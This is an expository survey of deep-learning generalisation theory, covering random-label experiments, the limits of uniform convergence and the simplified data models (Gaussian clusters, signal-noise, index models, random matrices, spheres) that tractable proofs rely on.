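# Tractable theoretical settings in deep-learning generalisation research

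## Why explaining generalisation requires assumptions about data and training

Generalisation is the ability of a trained machine-learning system to give correct answers on inputs outside its training data. Deep-learning theory tries to explain mathematically why neural networks generalise, and how this depends on the data, the network and the training method. Most of its theorems concern simplified cases, with artificial data, networks of one or two layers and an idealised form of training. Such a case is tractable if a theorist can derive the outcome of training on paper, without running it. Theorists study these cases partly because the full problem is too hard. A second reason comes from results published from 2016 onwards, which show that no account of generalisation for networks of the size people use can be accurate in every case unless it assumes something about the data or the training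 procedure.

### Networks, training and error

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into a score for each possible label, and it does so in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to every result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The width of a layer is the count of numbers it puts out, and the depth of a network is its count of layers. Theorists work most often with the two-layer network

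f(x) = a₁ ReLU(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + aₘ ReLU(⟨wₘ, x⟩),

where x is an input with d coordinates, m is the width, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product (multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add up the results). With two classes, +1 and −1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. A linear classifier is simpler still: it has no hidden layer and predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩.

Training starts from a set of n labelled examples and, usually, small random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is close to zero when f(x) has a large magnitude and the same sign as the label y. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size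 of each step. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

A network's training error is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong after training. Its test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same distribution wrong, which experimenters estimate on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. An over-parameterised network has many more weights than training examples. Such a network can usually fit every training label, including wrong ones, and theorists call such a fit interpolation.

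Theorems in this field usually use notation that ignores constant factors. A quantity is O(n) if it is at most some constant times n, Ω(n) if it is at least some constant times n, and Θ(n) if it is both. The notation o(1) stands for anything that shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical account of when a small training error justifies confidence in a small test error. It concerns the class of classifiers that the learner can return, which for a neural network means every function that some setting of its weights computes. A class has the uniform convergence property if, on a large enough random training set, training error and test error are close for all its members at once, whatever the distribution of the data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has this property exactly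 when its capacity is finite. Capacity is, roughly, how flexible the class is in fitting arbitrary labels. For binary classification, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The guarantee weakens as capacity grows relative to the size of the training set.

This theory is appealing because it needs few assumptions. Its guarantee covers every classifier in the class, including the one that training returns, so it holds for any training method and any data distribution, provided that all examples are drawn independently from that distribution.

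### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this style of explanation to a simple test. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and made a copy in which they replaced each true label with a random one. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on both versions. In the randomised copy, the images carry no information about the labels, so no network can do better than chance, 10%, on new images. The figures below are percentage accuracies for four networks with between 24 and 35 weights per training image, trained without explicit regularisation, meaning methods added to restrain the fit.

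| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of width 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of width 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

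The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had 0.11% accuracy on new images. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

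A bound on the generalisation gap that depends only on the class of functions and on n has the same value in both experiments, because neither the network nor the number of images has changed. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the real gap is about 14 points, so it can't explain why the network generalises better there. The usual measures of capacity have the same problem. One of them, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of a class in matching random ±1 labels, and the experiment suggests that it is close to its maximum for these networks.

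Practitioners do restrain their networks, for instance with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and this helps a little. Weight decay and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. But Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels with weight decay, and only AlexNet failed to.

Memorisation also requires far fewer weights than these networks have. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs in d dimensions. They choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, sort the inputs by position, and give each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Only the first unit is active at the first input, only the first two at the second, and so on, so they can solve for the output weights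 one at a time. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each (the size after cropping), this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

The same researchers republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They turned the experiment into a general test, in which a proposed measure of generalisation cannot be good if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data. They also noted that a full mathematical account was still missing, and in August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues still described the matter as heatedly debated.

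The random-label test does not rule out bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, because these properties can differ between true and random labels.

### Bounds that grow while the error falls

After 2016, many theorists derived generalisation bounds that depend on the trained weights. A typical bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector) by a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting point. It then divides by the margin, which is how far the correct label's score exceeds the next highest, and by the square root of n, the number of training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two such bounds change with n. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on handwritten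 digits from MNIST, updating the weights after each example, until the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose as n^0.68 because the norms in the numerator grew faster than the square root of n. At these rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the test error to less than a third and makes the bounds more than six times larger.

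Whether the bounds grow or shrink with the training set size n depends on the training settings. With batches of 32 examples the bounds shrank as n^(−0.23), though the test error shrank faster, as n^(−0.44). The measurements alone therefore show only that those particular bounds can grow with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence itself, and constructed an example in which they proved that it fails.

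The inputs in the example have K + D coordinates. The first K carry the signal 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n for a training set of size n. The other D coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 32/D, so the squared length of an input's noise vector ξ is about 32 however large D is. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, with learning rate 1, to increase the sum of y·h(x) over the training set, where h(x) is the classifier's output. The resulting weights are 2nu on the signal coordinates and y₁ξ₁ + … + yₙξₙ on the noise coordinates, which is the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

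One can now work out the output, multiplied by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer:

- On a training example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4. The example's own noise, which is part of the weights, contributes ‖ξ‖², about 32. The noise of the other examples contributes very little, because random vectors in very high dimension are almost at right angles to one another. The total is about 36.
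- On a fresh example the signal again contributes 4. The new noise vector has nothing to do with the weights, and its contribution is a random number of typical size 32√(n/D). With a thousand noise coordinates per training example that is about 1, and the classifier errs less than once in ten thousand cases.
- On a training example with its noise reversed, from ξ to −ξ, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32. The total is about −28, and the classifier is wrong on every such example.

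If the noise variance were 1/D instead of 32/D, the reversed noise would contribute only −1, and the signal would outweigh it.

Let S be the training set and S′ the same set with every noise vector negated. The classifier trained on S has near-zero test error but misclassifies every point in S′. S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S, because a Gaussian noise vector and its negation are equally probable.

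This makes even the most favourable form of uniform convergence fail. Nagarajan and Kolter required the bound to hold only for the classifiers that this learner returns on this distribution, and let it exclude a fraction δ of all possible training sets, provided the same sets are excluded for every classifier. For a random S, the probability that S is excluded is at most δ, as is the probability that S′ is excluded and the probability that the classifier's test error is above ε. The probability that the classifier gets some part of S′ right is at most 2δ/3. If δ is below a quarter, these probabilities add up to less than one, so for at least one S none of the four events occurs. The classifier trained on that S has a test error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′, which the bound has to cover. The bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, which is vacuous, even though the classifier is almost always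 right.

A uniform bound must hold even when a classifier trained on one dataset, S, is evaluated on another, S′, a pairing that never occurs in training. Generalisation concerns only a classifier paired with its own training data.

Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the test on a ReLU network, because a single step of a linear model is far from deep learning. They trained a two-layer network of width 100,000 to separate two classes lying on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, using n training examples, where n ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again yields an equally likely data set, and the network misclassified every point. Plots of the decision boundary show that it bulges around the training points and lies between the spheres elsewhere.

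The result applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in either direction, and it leaves open the possibility that explicit regularisation might make uniform convergence work. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) also shows how to keep part of the method. It compares the learned classifier with a surrogate that resembles it but belongs to a well-behaved class, applies uniform convergence to the surrogate, and bounds the remaining difference by other means. In linear regression, for example, the surrogate is the solution that the same procedure would find if the labels contained no noise. This approach requires finding a surrogate, which in this example means knowing both the training procedure and where the noise in the data lies.

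### No formula without assumptions

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem extends beyond uniform convergence to every rule that estimates test error from only the training set and the trained classifier. The proof uses a set of inputs that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The true labelling is chosen at random, and the learner sees the labels of at most half the inputs. One learner returns a particular classifier h whenever h fits the examples. If h is the true labelling, its test error is zero. Another learner picks at random among the classifiers that fit, and can return h from the same training set when the true labelling is different. In that case h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, for a test error of at least about a quarter. The training set and classifier are the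 same in both cases, so the rule gives the same estimate, which must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. Errors this large occur for nearly half of the combinations of learner and distribution that the theorem covers.

Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm does well on certain rich families of tasks, no bound on its generalisation error can be accurate for every distribution, even if the bound takes the algorithm into account. This is because a training set from a task on which the algorithm succeeds can look much like one from a task on which it fails. The researchers therefore recommend that every bound proposed for the over-parameterised case state its assumptions, and that future work focus on specific combinations of algorithm and distribution.

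They concede that others may care less about whether a bound is accurate in all cases, since one can check directly whether it is tight for a given trained network. This is reasonable for someone who wants a certificate for one network, although held-out examples provide one more easily. But it does not explain why the network generalises. For an algorithm that learns well, the explanation has to include a statement about the data. The random-label experiment shows the same without a theorem, because the network and the training procedure were identical and only the labels determined whether there was anything to generalise.

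### The four choices in a tractable setting

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, objective and learning rule, and treat separately the limits in which some size goes to infinity. A slightly different division makes proofs easier to follow. A tractable setting consists of a data distribution, a network, a training rule (the loss, the starting weights, the steps and when they stop) and a size regime, meaning the relative sizes of the input dimension, the width, n and sometimes the training time. Together, these choices must be simple enough for the outcome of training to be derived mathematically.

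Each assumption in Nagarajan and Kolter's example supports a specific step of the proof. Because the noise is Gaussian, the reversed data set is as likely as the original. Because the network is linear, its output splits into a signal part and a noise part. Starting from zero and taking one training step gives an explicit formula for the weights. Requiring D = Ω(n log n), for a fixed failure probability, keeps the noise of different examples from interfering. Removing any one of these assumptions breaks the proof as written. The conclusion may still hold without them, since the misclassified data set also appeared in the experiment with the spheres, which used a ReLU network, many training steps, no noise coordinates and fewer dimensions than examples.

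### Three senses of realism

Such a setting can be realistic in three senses. Its assumptions may be true of the networks and data that people use. Its predictions may match what experimenters measure outside it. Or the mechanism that produces the result in the proof may also produce it in practice.

True assumptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a theory to predict well. Simon and colleagues point to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes real parcels of gas well. For a linear model, gradient descent started from zero does converge to the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, but the prediction that a smaller norm means better generalisation can still fail. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed MNIST images for a model that is linear in its weights, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error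 fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

A theory can also make accurate predictions while describing the wrong mechanism. Theorists can closely predict the test error of a linearised network, which replaces the real network with its straight-line approximation around the starting weights. But unlike an ordinary network, a linearised network keeps the same internal representation of the data throughout training, and Simon and colleagues note that it often overestimates how many examples learning needs.

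Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example could qualify only in the third sense. Real images are not a fixed vector plus Gaussian noise, and the example predicts no error rate on any real data set. They conjecture that SGD on large networks likewise finds a boundary that is simple overall and irregular close to the training points. Their experiment with spheres supports this, because the irregularity appeared in a network whose training they did not idealise. A matching curve would be weaker support, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve. A better test is to change the feature on which the proof depends and see whether a real network's behaviour changes with it.

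## Simplified data models and the proofs that need them

Theorists who make an assumption about the data usually choose one of four data models, which are procedures for generating inputs and labels. Each model suits a particular proof technique, and that technique explains the model's odd features better than any resemblance to real images does.

### Four recipes for data

In an index model with isotropic Gaussian inputs, every coordinate of x is an independent standard normal number, so the distribution looks the same in every direction. The label depends on x only through its projections onto a few unknown directions. With one direction θ*, this is a single-index model, y = φ(⟨θ*, x⟩), where the link function φ takes a single number. With several directions it is a multi-index model. The teacher-student setup is a common special case: a small network with fixed weights, the teacher, supplies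 the labels, and a second network, the student, trains on them. (Knowledge distillation uses the same two words, but there the teacher has itself learned from data.)

In a Gaussian cluster model, each data point has a label y, either +1 or −1, and an input x = yμ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is Gaussian noise. The two classes form clouds centred on μ and −μ. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) uses a broader version, in which z need not be Gaussian and an adversary may corrupt a small fraction of the labels.

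The signal-noise model puts the signal and the noise in separate parts of the input. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each input has two patches of d coordinates. One patch, chosen at random, holds the signal yμ and the other holds Gaussian noise ξ. A small share of the training labels is then flipped. Kou and colleagues took the idea from images, where only some patches bear on the class, but the separation also helps the proof. A convolutional network applies the same weights w, called a filter, to both patches and adds the results, which gives ReLU(⟨w, yμ⟩) + ReLU(⟨w, ξ⟩), so the signal and the noise enter the output as separate terms. In a cluster model, the filter computes ReLU(⟨w, yμ⟩ + ⟨w, z⟩), which does not split into a signal term and a noise term.

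Inputs uniform on a sphere all have the same length, and every direction is equally likely. The label can be any function of the direction, with or without noise. In high dimension this distribution is close to an isotropic Gaussian, because the length of a Gaussian vector varies little, typically by about 1.3% in 3,072 dimensions.

| Data model | Main proof tool | What the tool requires of the inputs |
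|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian inputs, index-model target | Summary statistics, Hermite polynomials | Jointly Gaussian projections, no preferred direction |
| Isotropic Gaussian inputs, linear target, n and d in proportion | Random matrix theory | Squared lengths that settle to a known value |
| Gaussian clusters | Near-orthogonality, concentration | Dimension far above n, noise with a single peak |
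| Signal-noise model | Near-orthogonality, separate tracking of signal and noise | Dimension far above n, signal and noise in different patches |
| Uniform on a sphere | Spherical harmonics | Exact rotational symmetry |

### Why many proofs need n² dimensions

Two independent vectors ξ and ξ′ of d standard normal numbers are nearly orthogonal when d is large. The squared length of ξ is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it is about d, give or take √(2d). The inner product ⟨ξ, ξ′⟩ is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its size is typically about √d, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors is about 1/√d. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared length is 3,072 give or take 78, the inner product is around 55 in size, and the angle is within a degree or so of a right angle. Kou and colleagues prove near-orthogonality for all n noise vectors at once,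 with an extra logarithmic factor in the inner-product bound. With high probability, every squared length lies between d/2 and 3d/2, and no inner product between two of them exceeds 2√(d log(6n²/δ)) in size, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

Gradient descent builds weights out of the training inputs, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. Suppose the weights contain a sum of the examples' noise vectors, c₁ξ₁ + … + cₙξₙ, with coefficients of similar size c. The output on training example k then includes a term of about c·d from its own noise vector and a term of size c√d from each of the other n − 1 examples. If those other terms all have the same sign, they add up to about c·n√d, so the example's own term is guaranteed to be larger only if d > n√d, or equivalently d > n².

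CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition. Its n = 50,000 training images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072, while n² is 2.5 billion. The interference n√d could reach 2.8 million, about 900 times the example's own term. With d = 3,072, the argument covers at most 55 images.

In Frei and colleagues' proof, near-orthogonality prevents the mislabelled examples from dominating training. During gradient descent on the logistic loss, each example's gradient is scaled by g = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))), which is near 1 for a badly misclassified example and near 0 for a well-fitted one. A few mislabelled examples could therefore have too much influence if their g stayed large while the others' shrank. Frei and colleagues prove that the largest g never exceeds a constant multiple of the smallest. Suppose that example k has a much larger g than the rest. In one step, its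 own gradient raises y f(x) by an amount proportional to g·d, and the other examples can change it by at most about n(‖μ‖² + √d) times their own smaller g. If d is well above both n‖μ‖² and n√d, example k improves faster than the others and its g moves back towards theirs. These two requirements are the theorem's condition on the dimension, d ≥ C max{n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)}, where C is a large constant. Because the values of g stay comparable, the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns about μ.

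A second step of the same proof, from training to test error, requires the noise to have a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave (Frei and colleagues require a slightly stronger form). With such noise, any function that changes slowly with its input stays close to its average. The network's output is such a function, so if it is correct on average by a wide enough margin, the network is wrong on few new examples. The proof allows correlated Gaussian noise, provided that its variance is bounded in every direction. It does not cover a class made up of several distinct groups, such as dogs photographed on grass and dogs photographed indoors, because a log-concave density has only one peak.

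The n² condition is sufficient for these proofs, but the behaviour can occur without it. Kou and colleagues ran simulations with n = 20, and the run they plot in detail has d = 100, a quarter of n², and a signal of length 5. In that run, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached 0.1, the best possible value when a tenth of the labels are flipped. The gap between the best-fitted and worst-fitted training examples stayed below 6 throughout, so the balance between examples also held.

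### Relaxing near-orthogonality

The estimate n√d assumes that all the interference terms have the same sign. If the signs were random, the terms would largely cancel and their sum would be about √(nd), which is smaller than d when d exceeds n. A proof cannot simply assume random signs, because the coefficients learned in training depend on the data.

Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) get round this in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* by stacking the noise vectors, scaled to have length about 1, into a matrix. They then bound its singular values, which measure how much the matrix can stretch or shrink a vector. If d is at least a large enough multiple of n, all n singular values lie between two positive constants, so the squared length of c₁ξ₁ + … + cₙξₙ is within constant factors of c₁² + … + cₙ² for every choice of coefficients, including the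 coefficients that training produces. This lowers the requirement from d = Ω(n² log n) to d = Ω(n).

The proof still requires linearly separable training data, so some linear classifier must fit every label, including the flipped ones. This always holds when d is at least n, because the inputs are linearly independent. CIFAR-10 has 16 images per dimension, so it is outside this result too, though by a factor of 16 instead of 800,000. Frei and colleagues had asked as an open question what happens when there are more examples than dimensions but the network still has enough weights to fit the data.

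Correlations make the effective shortfall larger. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d (the variances along its principal directions), the expected squared length is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the typical inner product is the square root of the sum of their squares. The argument still holds with d replaced by (Σλ)²/Σλ², an effective dimension that equals d only when all the eigenvalues are equal. If the eigenvalues fell as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/3,072, the effective dimension would be about 45, and near-orthogonality would cover six examples. Images also have a few directions with large variance and many with little, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values.

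*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for linear classifiers: high dimension matters mainly because it makes the inputs nearly orthogonal, and correlated inputs can be nearly orthogonal too if enough eigenvalues are of roughly the same size. Earlier proofs required tails as thin as a Gaussian's, but this one requires only that certain moments be finite. It needs a larger dimension, though, because rare large coordinates produce large inner products. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) widens the class of distributions further, for linear models that interpolate with the smallest possible norm, but in its worked setting n must still be far smaller than the number of coordinates that carry no signal.

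### Summary statistics for Gaussian inputs

Proofs that assume nearly orthogonal data give inequalities, while those that assume isotropic Gaussian inputs can give the test error throughout training, because a few numbers are then enough to describe the network.

A student network has K hidden units, its teacher has M, and the input x has N dimensions. The student's output depends on x only through its pre-activations ⟨w_k, x⟩/√N, the inputs to its hidden units, and the teacher's output depends on x only through its own pre-activations. If x is isotropic Gaussian, all these pre-activations are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances determine their distribution. The covariances are the inner products of the weight vectors, divided by N: student with student (Q), student with teacher (R) and teacher with teacher (T). The test error is therefore a function of Q, R, T and the output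 weights. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) calls these quantities order parameters, a term from statistical physics.

The method also has to predict how Q and R change. One step of SGD on a fresh example adds a multiple of x to each w_k. The resulting change in Q and R depends on x only through the pre-activations and the squared length of x, which is close to N. The average change is again a Gaussian integral that depends only on Q, R, T and the output weights. The equations therefore close, meaning that the present values of the order parameters determine their rate of change. *Align, then memorise* (2020) gives the derivation. For two student units, two teacher units and 1,000 input dimensions, seven changing numbers (three in Q and four in R) replace 2,000 first-layer weights.

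*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that gradient descent has a rotational symmetry, meaning that rotating the teacher's and the student's weights together leaves the learning dynamics unchanged. The dynamics can therefore depend on the weight vectors only through their inner products, which rotation preserves.

*Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) lists two further assumptions. The input dimension must go to infinity, so that random fluctuations average out, and there must be enough data for training to use each example only once. If an example were reused, the weights would already depend on it, and its pre-activations would no longer follow the Gaussian formula. Because every training example is new to the network, there is no gap between training and test error to explain, and this version of the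 method cannot describe interpolation.

With correlated Gaussian inputs, the pre-activations are still jointly Gaussian, but the equations no longer close in the same variables. The covariances become ⟨w_k, Σw_l⟩/N, whose rate of change involves ⟨w_k, Σ²w_l⟩/N, whose rate of change involves Σ³, and so on. Closing the equations requires a separate set of order parameters for each distinct eigenvalue of Σ. With non-Gaussian inputs, covariances no longer determine the joint distribution of the pre-activations, so even the formula for the test error no longer holds. It may still hold approximately if each pre-activation is a sum of many small independent contributions. *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions* (2024) explores this kind of universality with inputs from Gaussian mixtures.

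Recent work in this line has mostly enlarged the network without changing the inputs. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) studies student and teacher networks whose number of hidden units grows with the input dimension, but keeps standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and a single pass over the data.

### Single-index models and the Hermite expansion

For a single-index target the reduction goes down to one number. Let the student be a single unit φ(⟨θ, x⟩), with the correct link function and a weight vector θ of length 1, and let m = ⟨θ, θ*⟩ measure how well θ is aligned with the hidden direction. Any reasonable φ is a sum of Hermite polynomials, φ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where h_k has degree k. These polynomials are useful because of how they behave on two standard normal numbers u and v with correlation m: the average of h_j(u)h_k(v) is mᵏ when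 j = k and zero otherwise. Half the mean squared error on fresh inputs is therefore

c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …

At a random start, the alignment m is about 1/√d in size, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. The first non-zero term after c₀ dominates the slope of the error in m, which drives learning. If that term has degree s, called the information exponent, the slope is proportional to m^(s − 1). For s = 1, the slope does not depend on the starting alignment. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) analyses the link function φ(z) = z² exp(−z²), which has c₁ = c₂ = c₃ = 0 and c₄ ≠ 0. Here s = 4, so the initial slope is proportional to m³, about six millionths, and SGD uses most of its examples to escape the starting point.

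According to Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023), in *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data*, this analysis relies on two properties of the Gaussian distribution, stability (sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian) and spherical symmetry. Without stability, the average of h_j(u)h_k(v) need not vanish for different j and k, and the terms of the expansion mix. Without symmetry, two student vectors with the same m can have different errors, so m alone does not describe the state of training. Bruna and colleagues prove that SGD can still recover the hidden direction efficiently when one or the other property fails, if the link function is known and the departure from Gaussian data satisfies certain conditions.

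Two results from 2025 show how much of the difficulty of these problems comes from the exact symmetry of the inputs. In *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025) show that ordinary SGD on correlated Gaussian inputs adapts to the covariance without first estimating it, and that the number of examples it needs depends on an effective dimension instead of d. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) gives the inputs a random bias. For example, a shift in the mean replaces φ(z) by φ(z + b) for some number b, and the shifted function usually has a non-zero coefficient c₁ even if φ does not, which largely removes the slow start. The paper also reports that for polynomial link functions SGD needs only about d log d examples if it may reuse them, so the information exponent describes one training rule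 on one input distribution, not the target function alone.

Two papers from 2026 move further from Gaussian inputs. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* keeps a target with several hidden directions but allows log-concave inputs. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* uses a target that depends on a few hidden ±1 variables. Part of its proof replaces the Hermite expansion with a separation argument. The random initial weights give the hidden variables random coefficients, so with high probability the weighted sums differ by more than a small ε for any two patterns that the output weights must tell apart.

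### Random matrices and exact test error

For linear models, Gaussian-like inputs make an exact formula for the test error possible even when the training set is reused until the model fits it. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ/2 times the squared norm of the weights. Let X be the d × n matrix whose columns are the inputs, θ* the true weights and ε the label noise. The solution, as *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) writes it for inputs with mean zero, is

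θ̂ = (I − λR)θ* + RXε/n, with R = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹.

The difficulty in analysing the test error comes entirely from R, a random d × d matrix. But the test error depends on R only through traces and similar weighted sums of its entries. When n and d grow with a fixed ratio c = d/n, these sums stop fluctuating, so one can replace R with a non-random matrix that gives the same values in the limit. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) formally defines such a matrix, called a deterministic equivalent.

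*Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) derives an explicit formula for the limit without a penalty, where the model is the smallest-norm solution. For isotropic inputs with c dimensions per example and label noise of variance σ², the noise adds σ²c/(1 − c) to the test error if c is below 1, and σ²/(c − 1) if c is above 1. With two dimensions per example it adds σ². With ten it adds only σ²/9, but the model then misses 90% of the signal's variance, because n examples span only n of the d directions. The formula also applies at CIFAR-10's proportions, c = 0.061, where the noise would add about 6.5% of σ², because random matrix theory, unlike near-orthogonality, does not need more dimensions than examples.

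It needs strong regularity in the inputs instead of near-orthogonality. Li and Sonthalia assume that rotating the noise part of the data matrix, on either side, does not change its distribution, and that its eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the known limit for matrices of independent entries. They then add one strong direction, called a spike, and the formula gains a term that depends on how the target is aligned with it. If c = 10, the spike gives its direction eleven times the variance of the others, and the true weight vector has length 1 and lies along the spike, then the squared error from missed signal is 2.5, compared with 0.9 for isotropic inputs. As a share of the target's variance, however, the error is smaller (22% against 90%).

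The method still works when the inputs have general correlations, but the covariance then enters through an equation that one usually has to solve numerically. The method can fail at the leave-one-out argument, which removes one example x, computes a matrix M from the others, and replaces xᵀMx by its average. If each input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random brightness b, its coordinates are still uncorrelated, but xᵀMx is now proportional to b² and varies between examples however large d is. A formula based only on the covariance of the inputs will then be wrong. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) handles a related case, in which the variances differ between examples according to a given profile, but it assumes a linear target with random coefficients.

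Theorists extend these formulas to networks through random feature models, which are two-layer networks that train only the output weights and leave the first layer at its random starting values. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse networks trained on both the values and the gradients of a single-index target. They replace the hidden features with Gaussian variables that have matching covariances, then apply the replica method, a calculation from statistical physics that lacks a general proof. They list which steps are heuristic and find close agreement between the result and 1,000 simulated runs in 100 dimensions. The simulations support the formula but give little evidence about data for which the Gaussian replacement fails.

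### Inputs on a sphere

The sphere is the natural setting for kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and each training input. A linearised network is a kernel method. For a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, the similarity of two inputs of equal length depends only on the angle between them. If the inputs are also uniform on the sphere, every such similarity function has the same eigenfunctions, the spherical harmonics, which are the equivalent of sine waves on a circle. One can then split any target function into harmonics and work out how well the kernel learns each part.

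In d dimensions there are d harmonics of degree 1 and about d²/2 of degree 2. A kernel method needs roughly as many examples as there are components to learn, because it cannot favour one direction over another. In 3,072 dimensions there are 4.7 million harmonics of degree 2, so 50,000 examples are enough for the linear part of a target but not for a general quadratic part. A target that depends on only one direction is no easier for the kernel. Simon and colleagues note that feature-learning networks provably need fewer examples for such targets, because they find the relevant direction.

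If the inputs are not uniform, the eigenfunctions depend on the input distribution and the count by degree no longer applies. Data concentrated near a low-dimensional surface can have far fewer components that matter. Theorists can still compute the eigenfunctions numerically from a data set, but without a closed formula.

The sphere also appears in proofs that do not take the dimension to infinity. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) trains finite-width networks on uniform spherical inputs and shows that the training error and the excess test error can both vanish as the sample size n grows while the dimension d stays fixed. The proof cannot assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, because points on a sphere of fixed dimension crowd together as their number grows. It shows that some trained networks can interpolate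 noisy data without harming test error when n is far above d, though it uses an initialization designed for this purpose.

### Assumptions that do not fix a distribution

Some recent theorems assume almost nothing about the data. *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) treats networks with a smooth activation function trained by SGD and requires only that inputs and outputs be bounded. However, Gastpar and colleagues proved that in the over-parameterised case, a bound that holds for every bounded distribution will be far from the true error for some of them.

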